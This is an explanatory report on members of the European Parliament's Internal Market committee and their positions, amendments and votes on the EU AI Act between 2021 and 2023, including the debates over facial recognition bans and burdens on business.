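# Members of the European Parliament's Internal Market committee, 2019 to 2024, and their positions on the EU AI Act

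## Who sat on the committee, and what the records show

The European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) is responsible for product rules, customs, consumer rights and much of the EU's digital legislation. Together with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), it led Parliament's work on the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI. Most IMCO members never held a formal role on that law, so anyone studying their positions has to piece them together from the amendments they tabled, their speeches in debates and their votes.

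The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some practices, including social scoring. *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023), a report from SCL, a British society of technology lawyers, gives social scoring as an example of unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, may be sold or supplied only if they meet requirements on matters like data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and similar systems face lighter rules, mainly that people must be told they are dealing with a machine. Most other software faces no new obligations. The final law also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind ChatGPT.

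The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settled a position, then negotiated a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. IMCO and LIBE voted on Parliament's position in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it in June. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a last round of more than 37 hours, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. The two committees approved the deal in February 2024, and the full Parliament in March.

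### Two committees, one law

The Commission had modelled much of the Act on EU product law. A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment before sale, much as a machine or a medical device does, and IMCO handles rules of that kind. But the Act also determines when the police may use facial recognition in public places, and LIBE handles policing, data protection and fundamental rights. After months of argument over which committee should lead, Parliament gave the file to both under Rule 58 of its rules of procedure, which provides for joint meetings and a joint vote.

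The committee therefore started work late. It first exchanged views with the Commission on 25 January 2022, nine months after the proposal, according to a timetable in the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) of IMCO's March 2023 meeting. It held a hearing on 21 March and discussed the draft report on 11 May, and members had until noon on 1 June to table amendments. In March 2023 the committee expected to vote on 26 April, but it voted on 11 May 2023.

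IMCO began the term with 45 full members and 45 substitutes. Substitutes may attend and speak, but they vote only in place of an absent full member of the same political group. The groups choose their own members. The European Parliament's *Members of Parliament’s committees and subcommittees* sets out the rule that committees should reflect the make-up of the whole Parliament as far as possible. In July 2019 that gave the centre-right EPP 11 full seats, the centre-left S&D nine, the liberal Renew seven and the Greens/EFA five. The conservative ECR and the far-right ID had four each, The Left (then called GUE/NGL) had two, and members outside any group had three.

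For each law, one member of the European Parliament (MEP) acts as rapporteur, drafting Parliament's position and leading its negotiation. The political groups compete for these posts through their coordinators, who meet in private and use points to claim reports. On 28 March 2023, for example, the S&D used two points for the law promoting the repair of goods, and the Greens/EFA used one for a report about addictive design. The AI Act had two rapporteurs because two committees led on it. Brando Benifei, an Italian in the S&D, was IMCO's rapporteur, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian in Renew, was LIBE's.

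Other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who monitor the proposed law for their group and negotiate compromises with the rapporteur. IMCO's shadows on the AI Act included Deirdre Clune (EPP), Svenja Hahn (Renew) and Kim Van Sparrentak (Greens/EFA). Committee minutes name the rapporteurs but not the shadows. Parliament lists the shadows for each law in its Legislative Observatory, an online database of procedures.

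### The chairs and vice-chairs

Petra De Sutter, a Belgian Green, was IMCO's first chair of the term. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020) show her still presiding on 2 September 2020, but she left soon afterwards to join the Belgian government. Anna Cavazzini, a German Green who had started the term as a substitute, succeeded her on 26 October 2020, according to IEU Monitoring, an EU news service. The Commission proposed the AI Act after this change, so Cavazzini was chair for all of the committee's work on it.

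Halfway through the term, the committee re-elected Cavazzini's four vice-chairs by acclamation, with Andrus Ansip (Renew) as first vice-chair, followed by Maria Grapini (S&D), Krzysztof Hetman (EPP) and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques (S&D). Hetman still held the post in October 2023 and was later replaced by Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian member of the EPP.

### The members in spring 2023

The table is based on the attendance record of IMCO's meeting of 27 and 28 March 2023, about six weeks before the joint vote on the AI Act. The record separates full members from substitutes but lists only those who attended: 36 full members, including the chair and vice-chairs, and 14 substitutes.

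The last column adds six MEPs who are missing from the attendance record but probably had full seats. All six held full seats in July 2019 and voted in IMCO in March 2023 or later. Two of them, Pablo Arias Echeverría and Markus Buchheit, voted at the March meeting, so the attendance record is incomplete even for that day.

| Group | Full members | Substitutes | Probably full members, not on the attendance record |
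|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | Krzysztof Hetman (Poland, vice-chair); Deirdre Clune (Ireland, AI Act shadow); Lara Comi (Italy); Arba Kokalari (Sweden); Andrey Kovatchev (Bulgaria); Antonius Manders (Netherlands); Andreas Schwab (Germany); Tomislav Sokol (Croatia, later vice-chair); Tom Vandenkendelaere (Belgium); Marion Walsmann (Germany) | Salvatore De Meo (Italy); Geoffroy Didier (France); Romana Tomc (Slovenia) | Pablo Arias Echeverría (Spain); Ivan Štefanec (Slovakia) |
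| S&D | Maria Grapini (Romania, vice-chair); Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques (Portugal, vice-chair); Alex Agius Saliba (Malta); Brando Benifei (Italy, AI Act rapporteur); Biljana Borzan (Croatia); Adriana Maldonado López (Spain); Leszek Miller (Poland); René Repasi (Germany); Christel Schaldemose (Denmark) | Clara Aguilera (Spain); Marc Angel (Luxembourg); Tsvetelina Penkova (Bulgaria) | – |
| Renew | Andrus Ansip (Estonia, vice-chair); Dita Charanzová (Czechia); Sandro Gozi (France); Róża Thun und Hohenstein (Poland) | Vlad-Marius Botoş (Romania); Ivars Ijabs (Latvia); Karen Melchior (Denmark) | Svenja Hahn (Germany, AI Act shadow); Morten Løkkegaard (Denmark) |
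| Greens/EFA | Anna Cavazzini (Germany, chair); David Cormand (France); Alexandra Geese (Germany); Marcel Kolaja (Czechia); Kim Van Sparrentak (Netherlands, AI Act shadow) | Malte Gallée (Germany) | – |
| ECR | Adam Bielan (Poland); Eugen Jurzyca (Slovakia); Beata Mazurek (Poland) | Carlo Fidanza (Italy); Kosma Złotowski (Poland) | – |
| ID | Virginie Joron (France); Jean-Lin Lacapelle (France) | Marco Campomenosi (Italy); Isabella Tovaglieri (Italy) | Alessandra Basso (Italy); Markus Buchheit (Germany) |
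| The Left | Kateřina Konečná (Czechia); Anne-Sophie Pelletier (France) | – | – |
| Non-attached | Miroslav Radačovský (Slovakia) | – | – |

The table marks only the three shadow rapporteurs named above, so unmarked members may also have had a role on the file. The substitutes' column is also far from complete, since most of the 45 substitutes in 2019 would have had no reason to attend an ordinary meeting.

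### Arrivals and departures

The European Parliament's *Acta* (2019), the minutes of its sitting of 4 July 2019, contains the complete list of members. Of the 36 full members at the March 2023 meeting, 27 were already full members on that list. The S&D changed least. Eight of its nine full members in March 2023 had also been full members in July 2019, and the ninth, René Repasi, had taken over Evelyne Gebhardt's seat in Parliament in February 2022.

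Seven people left the committee at the end of January 2020 because of Brexit. Dinesh Dhamija (Renew), John Longworth (non-attached) and Brian Monteith (non-attached) were full members. John Howarth (S&D), Phil Bennion (Renew), Christian Allard (Greens/EFA) and Lucy Elizabeth Harris (non-attached) were substitutes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so none of the seven worked on it.

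Apart from the British members, De Sutter and Gebhardt, five of the original full members had disappeared from IMCO's voting records by 2023:

- Dan-Ştefan Motreanu (EPP)
- Kris Peeters (EPP)
- Pierre Karleskind (Renew)
- Hynek Blaško (ID)
- Marco Zullo (non-attached)

Two others, Vlad-Marius Botoş and Carlo Fidanza, had gone from full member to substitute. Some people also joined and left between the two dates. Andrea Caroppo, for instance, was a full member at a meeting in February 2022, according to the European Parliament (2022), but not at the one in March 2023.

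Nine full members at the March 2023 meeting had not been full members in July 2019. Cavazzini, Hetman and Radačovský had moved up from substitute. Clune, Comi, Vandenkendelaere, Repasi, Gozi and Lacapelle were new to the committee, and Gozi was in Parliament only because Brexit had freed some British seats for other countries. Thun und Hohenstein kept her full seat but moved from the EPP to Renew, so she counts as an EPP member in 2019 and a Renew member in 2023.

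The committee's membership kept changing after its vote on the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Protokol* (2024) of the IMCO meeting on 24 January 2024 shows that Laura Ballarín Cereza (S&D), Włodzimierz Karpiński (EPP) and Stelios Kouloglou (The Left) voted there. None of them was at the March 2023 meeting. Hetman and Maldonado López did not vote on 24 January.

### What each kind of record can prove

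The best evidence of a member's position is a roll-call vote, in which Parliament publishes each MEP's choice by name. The committee roll calls on the AI Act, however, combine IMCO and LIBE. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) for 11 May 2023 lists 102 voters by political group but not by committee. Matching those names against the March attendance record identifies 28 of IMCO's 36 full members. Most of the remaining voters came from LIBE or were substitutes and stand-ins, and some cannot be assigned to a committee with confidence. Jan-Christoph Oetjen of Renew, for example, was a substitute on LIBE in July 2019, stood in at an IMCO vote in March 2023, and voted in the joint session that May. Any statement about how IMCO alone voted therefore depends on a reconstruction of which voters belonged to it.

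Press reports can't replace the official roll call. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported 84 votes in favour on 11 May, but the roll call lists 83.

Joint attendance lists have the same defect. IMCO met with the Committee on International Trade in October 2023, and the attendance list in the European Parliament's *Acta* (2023) shows Andrey Kovatchev as both a full member and a substitute, presumably because he was a full member of one committee and a substitute on the other. Lacapelle, a full member of IMCO in March, appears only as a substitute. He may have lost his full seat in between, but a list that combines two committees is weak evidence of that.

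Eight of the 36 full members from the March meeting did not vote on 11 May: Comi, Kovatchev, Vandenkendelaere, Grapini, Maldonado López, Bielan, Mazurek and Radačovský. Their absence alone does not show that they opposed the text. Members who disliked it could vote against it or abstain, and 19 people did one or the other. Five of the eight were back to vote in IMCO on 23 May, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) of that meeting, which suggests that they had just missed a session. However, an MEP can stay away on purpose to avoid a difficult vote.

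An MEP's vote on a whole law is also weak evidence of their views on its parts. Before the final vote in June 2023, the full Parliament voted separately on a series of individual amendments, many of them to Article 5, which contains the bans. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), a page on a site that tracks plenary votes, lists them one by one. An MEP could support the final text even after losing all of these votes, or reject it for some other reason after winning them.

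How members voted also depended on the question put to them. On 28 March 2023 IMCO voted 25 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to adopt a report on financial contracts concluded at a distance. All nine S&D members who took part abstained. In the next vote the committee decided, by 41 to 1, to open negotiations on the same text, and eight of those nine voted in favour. The second result alone would make support for the report look nearly unanimous.

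Committee minutes list who spoke on each item, but finding out what they said requires the recording. Trilogues leave no public roll call. Leaks from the AI Act trilogues were common enough that IMCO wrote to Parliament's president about them, and the group coordinators heard of her reply in January 2024. Amendments give the most detail on what a member wanted, because they contain exact wording and the names of the MEPs who tabled them. However, many carry several signatures, and a signature does not show who wrote the text.

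## Early positions and the amendments of 2022

In 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, IMCO dealt with automated decision-making and wrote an opinion on AI ethics. That October, Parliament adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI, which the Commission later cited in the preamble to its proposal (recital 5). Committee opinions and resolutions are compromises between political groups, so they are poor evidence of what any one member wanted.

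Signed amendments are better evidence. In December 2021, several IMCO members signed amendments to a draft report by Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. The draft, by Axel Voss (EPP), called for a properly funded mechanism to supervise the enforcement of future AI laws across the EU. The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) lists Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques and Adriana Maldonado López among the five S&D members who signed a change to that paragraph. Leitão-Marques, Brando Benifei and Christel Schaldemose also signed an S&D amendment on making it easier to move university research into industry. The next amendment in the document came from Renew, and its signatories included Andrus Ansip, Dita Charanzová, Karen Melchior and Svenja Hahn. Little of this was controversial, but the signatures followed group lines, as many would again in June 2022.

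### Amendments in other committees

Five other committees gave opinions on the AI Act, and some IMCO members also sat on those committees, so they could propose changes months before IMCO's own deadline.

In March 2022, Leitão-Marques and René Repasi (both S&D) tabled amendments in the Legal Affairs Committee that again concerned ethics. Amendment 310 would have based the whole law on "ethical principles". Amendment 340, on Leitão-Marques's list, would have made codes of conduct mandatory for all AI systems, extending the law well beyond high-risk systems to a great deal of ordinary software.

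In the culture committee, Morten Løkkegaard (Renew) proposed adding the words "without hindering the innovation" to recital 1, according to Parltrack, an independent website that compiles Parliament's records. Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) drafted that committee's opinion, but the opinion is weak evidence of his own views because a committee can amend its rapporteur's draft before adopting it. Kateřina Konečná (The Left) and Kosma Złotowski (ECR) tabled amendments in the transport committee in May.

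### How many amendments there were

Benifei and Tudorache's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, dated 20 April 2022, was the starting point for the amendments in IMCO and LIBE. It set out the changes that the two rapporteurs wanted to make to the Commission's text. They chose a very broad definition of AI and added to the list of high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. On 11 May, the committee chairs gave members two more weeks to table amendments, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported. The amendments are dated 13 June.

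Parliament published the amendments in nine documents. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 30 juni 2022 kl. 14.00–16.00* (2022), the Swedish version of the minutes of the joint meeting on 30 June, lists all nine but gives no total, and press figures differ. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) put the total at more than 3,300, though it wrongly named Legal Affairs as one of the two lead committees. Agence Europe reported "some 3,000 amendments".

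Both figures may be right. The members' amendments in the joint file start at around number 310, presumably because the rapporteurs' draft used the earlier numbers. If the last amendment was numbered just above 3,300, members tabled about 3,000.

The minutes do not list the signatories either. Showing that a particular IMCO member tabled no amendments would require searching all nine documents for the member's name.

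### Why the number of amendments per member misleads

Parltrack lists amendments by member and credits each one in full to every co-signatory, so ranking MEPs by their totals would count shared amendments more than once. Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* (the number at the end is the AI Act's procedure number) opens with Amendment 311, which adds a reference to an opinion of the European Central Bank, followed by Amendment 348, which adds support for small companies and start-ups to recital 5. Dragoş Tudorache's list of 361 amendments also opens with Amendment 311.

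The two figures add up to 724, but the number of different texts is certainly lower. Parltrack's *193 Amendments of Sandro GOZI related to 2021/0106(COD)* also opens with Amendments 311 and 348. Gozi's total is much smaller than Hahn's, so he cannot have signed every amendment she signed.

The S&D lists overlap too. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* credits her with 353 amendments. That list and Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)* both open with Amendment 310 in Legal Affairs. The committee's own document, the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), lists Ibán García Del Blanco, Tiemo Wölken, Repasi and Leitão-Marques as signatories. Parltrack's lists for individual members leave out co-signatories, so only the official document shows that the amendment was joint.

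The totals also combine amendments from different committees. Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* begins with Amendments 80 and 83, both from the transport committee. The totals for Leitão-Marques and Hahn include their Legal Affairs amendments.

Some texts count twice for the same person. Hahn's Amendments 450 and 451 are identical, as are 464 and 467, presumably because two sets of members tabled the same wording and she joined both. She also signed two competing versions of one sentence, Amendments 374 and 375. In both, the term "remote biometric identification" should not cover systems that merely check that people are who they claim to be, but only Amendment 375 makes prior consent a condition when a system confirms someone's identity. Her signature alone does not show which version she preferred.

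Each committee numbers its own amendments, so the same number can refer to different texts. Amendment 462 in the joint IMCO and LIBE file is a proposal by Arba Kokalari (EPP) to delete a recital on facial recognition, while Amendment 462 in Legal Affairs is a new definition of AI that Hahn signed. Leitão-Marques's list contains two different amendments for each of the numbers 325, 326 and 343. A citation therefore needs the committee or the date as well as the number. In the rest of this section, numbers refer to the joint file unless the text names another committee.

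Parltrack also prints deleted and new text together without marking which is which. Its *63 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows a fine of "41 %" of turnover where Kokalari wanted to cut 4% to 1%. It also shows a period of "124 months" where the Commission had proposed 12, and the new figure could be 24 or 4.

### The definition of AI

The Commission defined AI as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions and uses at least one technique from a list in Annex I. The list had three parts: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and a group that included statistical, search and optimisation methods. The third was the hardest to defend as a description of AI, since much conventional software uses statistics or optimisation.

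Kokalari wanted to delete it (Amendment 3021). Her Amendment 908 would also have required a system to infer how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". Together, the two amendments would have excluded many older programs from the law.

Isabella Tovaglieri, an Italian ID member and IMCO substitute, took a similar position. Parltrack's *73 Amendments of Isabella TOVAGLIERI related to 2021/0106(COD)* begins with Amendment 145, which separates AI from "more traditional software systems". Her example was logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome. She considered such methods transparent enough for people to explain and interpret. The amendment's low number suggests that she tabled it in one of the committees giving an opinion.

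In Amendment 360, Leitão-Marques proposed adding a list of techniques to recital 6, including the statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation and optimisation that Kokalari wanted to remove.

Hahn's main concern was agreement with other countries. Amendment 358 called for a definition in line with "internationally accepted definitions" and for the Commission to hold talks with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, if the OECD changed its definition. This position is harder to classify as narrow or broad because the law's scope would depend partly on what the OECD decided.

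### The list of high-risk uses

Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and Kokalari tried to shorten several entries. The Commission had included software for advertising jobs, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Her Amendment 3107 would have covered only systems that make the final decision on whom to recruit. A program that rejected most applicants before a manager saw the rest might then have escaped the rules, depending on what counted as a final decision.

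Her Amendment 3092 exempted safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity if other EU or sector-specific rules already applied. The transport committee's opinion of July 2022, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2023), included nearly the same exemption for utilities. Jörgen Warborn, another Swedish member of the EPP, worked on that opinion and may be the link. His Amendment 89 in the transport committee, on police use of biometrics, opens with the same words as Kokalari's Amendment 489, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. This suggests that they worked from a common text, though it doesn't show who wrote it.

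Kokalari also wanted to make the list harder to extend. The Commission's proposal allowed it to add high-risk uses through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block but not rewrite. Her Amendment 1486 would have deleted the criteria for doing so. Under her Amendment 2967, the Commission would review the list every year and propose a new law if the list needed changing.

Konečná wanted more systems treated as high-risk. Parltrack records an amendment she proposed in the transport committee that classed a system as high-risk if it affected over 20 million of its users' customers or beneficiaries in the EU, unless a public authority put it into service. In the Commission's proposal, "users" are mainly the organisations that deploy AI. Her Amendment 169 in the same committee added systems that create foreseeable high risks when combined.

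The committee adopted its opinion on 12 July by 37 votes to 1, with four abstentions. Konečná cast the only vote against. This fits her wish for a longer list, but the opinion covered many other matters and the roll call does not record members' reasons. Złotowski, Carlo Fidanza and Salvatore De Meo, all IMCO substitutes in March 2023, voted in favour. Marco Campomenosi, another of the substitutes, abstained with the rest of the ID group.

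Leitão-Marques of the S&D proposed expanding the reasons for calling a system high-risk in Legal Affairs Amendment 364. The Commission's recital covered significant harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and she added the environment, democracy and the rule of law. These additions would have given the Commission and courts more grounds for treating a system as dangerous, but they amended a recital and did not themselves add any use to Annex III.

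### Remote biometric identification

The Commission proposed to ban the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for victims of crime (including missing children), to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects of certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve each use in advance.

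Kokalari (Amendment 462) and Hahn (Amendment 464) both proposed deleting recital 19, which explains the ban and its exceptions, but their identical amendments were parts of opposite plans.

Hahn wanted a ban without the exceptions. Her Amendment 450 added this sentence to recital 18: "The use of those systems in publicly accessible places should therefore be prohibited." Amendment 443 proposed a further ban on systems that profile individuals to predict whether they will commit a crime, on the grounds that such systems carry a risk of discrimination and violate the presumption of innocence.

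Kokalari wanted to lift the ban on real-time identification by the police. Her Amendment 1230 deleted the ban from Article 5, and Amendment 3155 put this use on the high-risk list instead, so the police could have used systems that met the high-risk requirements. Amendment 489 appears to keep a recital about prior authorisation, but Amendment 1365 deleted the binding paragraph that required it.

The Commission had proposed logging and human oversight for all remote biometric identification systems because errors in them can lead to discrimination. Złotowski's Amendment 97 in the transport committee, listed first in Parltrack's *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, kept the logging but required human oversight only "when appropriate" and where it had proven added value. A provider could therefore have argued that a particular system did not need human oversight.

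### Burdens on business

Kokalari set out her general view in Amendment 329, where she called for a "permissive legislative framework" and warned that overregulation would move money from research to compliance. In a similar but more mildly worded amendment, Voss, also in the EPP, asked for a "predictable and proportionate environment" for low-risk industrial AI, according to Parltrack.

Her other amendments gave this view practical effect:

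| Subject | Commission's proposal | Kokalari's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for breaking most of the rules | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €1 million or 1% (2852) |
| Public database of high-risk systems | Providers register systems listed in Annex III before sale or use | No database and no registration (2243, 2606) |
| How long providers must keep documents for the authorities | 10 years | Five years (2239) |
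| When fines start to apply | 12 months after the law enters into force | 24 months (3004) |
| Unjustified national action against a system | No compensation | The country repays the operator's costs and lost revenue (2744) |

The lower fines would have mattered most to large companies. For a firm with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would have dropped from €400 million to €100 million. Without the database, journalists, researchers and others could not have looked up which high-risk systems were on sale.

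Renew's amendments were more selective. Hahn's Amendment 404 dealt with general-purpose AI, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under it, the original developer would have had to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that adapted the system for a specific use covered by the law would have taken on the provider's full duties. The developer would have had to give that company the information it needed to comply, but could have protected its trade secrets. For a small firm building a recruitment tool on a large company's model, this could have meant more work.

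Leitão-Marques paid more attention to how AI might harm workers and the environment. Amendment 325 in the joint file stated that the law should not affect the right to strike or collective agreements, nor prevent later legislation on workers' rights. Amendment 326 suggested a separate EU fund to help labour markets adjust to AI. Amendment 343 called for fully decarbonised data centres by January 2050 and for countries and telecoms companies to publish information on AI's energy use. Konečná raised a similar concern in the transport committee, where she proposed in Amendment 80 that providers and users document the resources any AI system consumed. This would have meant extra paperwork even for low-risk systems.

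The Commission wanted one set of rules so that companies could sell the same system in every EU country, but MEPs on both the left and the right proposed giving national governments more freedom to set their own. Leitão-Marques's Legal Affairs Amendment 339 would have let governments add measures on transparency and human oversight. Jean-Paul Garraud, a French MEP in the ID group who did not belong to IMCO, wanted to give governments "a clear possibility" of restricting AI, according to Parltrack's *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Either change could also have burdened companies with different requirements in different countries.

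### The joint meeting of 30 June 2022

IMCO and LIBE discussed the amendments on 30 June. They had scheduled two hours, but the meeting lasted 59 minutes. Ansip chaired for IMCO, alongside Maite Pagazaurtundúa, a vice-chair of LIBE. (The European Parliament's *Protokol Mødet den 30. juni 2022 kl. 14.00-16.00* (2022), the Danish version of the minutes, mistakenly calls Ansip IMCO's chair in places.)

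After the chairs and the two rapporteurs, Tom Vandenkendelaere (EPP) spoke for IMCO, Voss (EPP) and Petar Vitanov (S&D) for LIBE, and Hahn (Renew) for IMCO. Sergey Lagodinsky then spoke for the Greens/EFA and Cornelia Ernst for The Left, each for both committees. Voss and Lagodinsky spoke again, for Legal Affairs and the culture committee, followed by Irina Orssich from the Commission. The rapporteurs and chairs closed the debate.

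Apart from Ansip, who chaired, Vandenkendelaere was the only IMCO member to speak who was neither a rapporteur nor a shadow rapporteur. Deirdre Clune, the EPP's shadow in IMCO, was not on the attendance record, so Vandenkendelaere may have been standing in for her. According to the European Parliament minutes, Andreas Schwab, Antonius Manders and Miroslav Radačovský attended but did not speak. No one from the ECR or ID spoke. Kokalari, whose amendments would have changed the law greatly, was also not on the attendance record.

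Ansip announced that the next meeting would probably be in late September. The next committee discussion of the file that the European Parliament report lists was on 26 October.

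## The votes of 2023

IMCO and LIBE voted on the AI Act on 11 May 2023, after the political groups had negotiated the roughly 3,000 amendments into a compromise text. In several places it was stricter than the Commission's proposal. The text banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, even to find a missing child, and let them search recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's permission. Parliament's press release also listed new bans on predictive policing, on emotion recognition in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, and on scraping images from social media to build facial recognition databases. Agence Europe reported that in the last weeks of negotiation the groups had also extended the text to cover the recommender systems of the largest online platforms.

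### The committee vote of 11 May

The European Parliament roll call shows 83 votes in favour, seven against and 12 abstentions. Judging by the March roster, 38 of the voters belonged, or probably belonged, to IMCO. The table includes 28 full members, four probable full members (Štefanec, Hahn, Løkkegaard and Basso) and six substitutes (Didier, Penkova, Botoş, Melchior, Złotowski and Tovaglieri).

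| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | Clune, Didier, Hetman, Manders, Sokol, Štefanec, Walsmann | Kokalari | Schwab |
| S&D | Agius Saliba, Benifei, Borzan, Leitão-Marques, Miller, Penkova, Repasi, Schaldemose | – | – |
| Renew | Botoş, Gozi, Hahn, Melchior, Thun und Hohenstein | – | Ansip, Charanzová, Løkkegaard |
| Greens/EFA | Cavazzini, Cormand, Geese, Kolaja, Van Sparrentak | – | – |
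| ECR | Złotowski | Jurzyca | – |
| ID | Joron, Lacapelle | – | Basso, Tovaglieri |
| The Left | – | Konečná, Pelletier | – |

IMCO's members cast 28 votes in favour and four against, with six abstentions. The other 64 voters, mostly from LIBE, split 55 to three, also with six abstentions. IMCO's members therefore made up a little over a third of the voters but ten of the 19 who voted against or abstained.

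These figures could be off by a few members, because a substitute on IMCO may have voted in a LIBE seat that day. The committee report, which the European Parliament (2023) dates to 22 May, records whether each voter was a full member, a substitute or a stand-in, but not for which committee. It lists Vlad-Marius Botoş as a full member and Róża Thun und Hohenstein as a substitute, the reverse of their positions in March. They may have swapped seats, or one of them may have voted for LIBE.

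Agence Europe reported 84 votes in favour, the same figure as in Parliament's press release. The committee report repeats 83 and does not mention the discrepancy. It also names 102 people as present for the final vote, which is the sum of 83, seven and 12, so the list has no name for an 84th vote. Table.Media had already reported 83 in its article of 12 May. The press office may have used a provisional count from the meeting room, but nobody seems to have explained the difference, and one vote would not have changed the result.

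The S&D and the Greens/EFA each voted as a bloc. In ID, the four French voters, including Virginie Joron and Jean-Lin Lacapelle from IMCO, supported the text, while the Italian, German and Danish voters abstained.

### The reasons for opposing or abstaining

The best evidence of the dissenters' reasons is the plenary debate of 13 June, a month after the committee vote. *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the European Parliament's full record of the debate, shows that six of the ten spoke or submitted written statements. None of the six mentioned how they had voted in May, so their reasons for those votes must be partly inferred from their arguments in June.

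Eugen Jurzyca (ECR), who voted against, objected to the cost. In his written statement he argued that AI could greatly raise productivity and that the EU invested far less in it than the United States or China. He claimed that British regulation would cost a tenth as much as the EU's, but gave no source. He also thought the EU's approach too rigid and too detailed. He wrote that the UK was relying on principles such as fairness and transparency, whereas the EU wanted to make companies responsible for their employees' AI literacy.

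Arba Kokalari (EPP) also voted against, but she spoke mainly about policing. She asked MEPs to let police use AI in real time to stop terrorist attacks and kidnappings, and said that Parliament should be protecting citizens instead of terrorists. Her 2022 amendments had gone far beyond policing, so facial recognition was probably not her only objection. In June, however, she said little about burdens on business, except that she wanted a law that worked for both digitalisation and security.

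Andrus Ansip (Renew) explained his abstention more clearly than any of the other abstainers. He opposed a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in public places and wanted courts to be able to authorise it for preventing or solving especially serious crimes. He also argued that if nobody in Europe could use the technology, nobody in Europe would develop it. He wanted AI to be safe, transparent and under human control, and raised no objection to the rest of the text.

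Dita Charanzová (Renew) also abstained, but her complaint was broader. She compared AI to a hammer, which people keep using even though they sometimes hit their fingers with it. She accepted that AI needed guidelines but said that "banning innovation goes far too far". She did not name any provision, but she mentioned fighting terrorism as one of AI's benefits, which suggests that the facial recognition ban was among the things she disliked.

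Andreas Schwab's (EPP) abstention is harder to explain, because he later called the text an exceptionally good compromise and welcomed rules that would be the same in all 27 countries. He had also been concerned that makers of medical technology might have to follow two sets of rules for the same product, and he said the text avoided this. The only change he defended was an exception to the facial recognition ban for cases of missing children and terrorism. He argued that countries with a history of terrorism had a national identity that the EU should respect. His support for this exception is the most likely reason he abstained.

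Kateřina Konečná (The Left) voted against the text because she thought it too weak. She objected mainly to its definition of high-risk systems. She argued that software that decides school admissions, hiring or dismissals should always be high-risk, but the committees' text did not automatically classify it that way. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, the text reserved the label for systems that could seriously undermine people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or the environment. A company could therefore argue that its recruitment tool did not reach that threshold.

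Konečná also wanted to ban employers from using AI to monitor workers without their consent. She and Cornelia Ernst, a LIBE member from the same group, had tabled amendments on these points. Konečná told the plenary that she could not support the law unless the amendments passed.

The remaining four, Anne-Sophie Pelletier, Morten Løkkegaard, Alessandra Basso and Isabella Tovaglieri, neither spoke in the debate nor submitted a statement. Pelletier voted the same way as Konečná, her only colleague from The Left among IMCO's full members, and may have agreed with her. Basso and Tovaglieri may have shared the views of Alessandro Panza, a member of the same Italian party. He supported the law in principle but warned against a "bulimia" of rules that would burden small companies, and he wanted the police to be able to use AI against terrorism. Løkkegaard had asked in 2022 for a law that did not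 hinder innovation, but this does little to explain his vote on a text of several hundred pages.

The opposition in IMCO thus came from two sides that could not both have been satisfied, since Jurzyca would have cut duties on companies and Konečná would have added to them. The first side was itself divided between members who disliked the burden on business and those, like Ansip, who mainly wanted to give the police more freedom. Jurzyca would have needed a different law, but a change to a single article might have won over Ansip.

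### Facial recognition in the plenary

The groups had already clashed over facial recognition on 11 May, when the two committees held a separate vote on the ban. The committees upheld it by 58 votes to ten, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. The rapporteurs had expected a closer result. The EPP opposed the ban, but only 29 of its members took part in the final vote that day, so more than a dozen of the 46 MEPs who voted against the ban or abstained probably came from other groups.

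The EPP then tried again in the plenary. It had first wanted to allow the technology more generally, but now proposed returning to the Commission's exceptions for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The groups' agreement not to table new amendments had broken down, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*.

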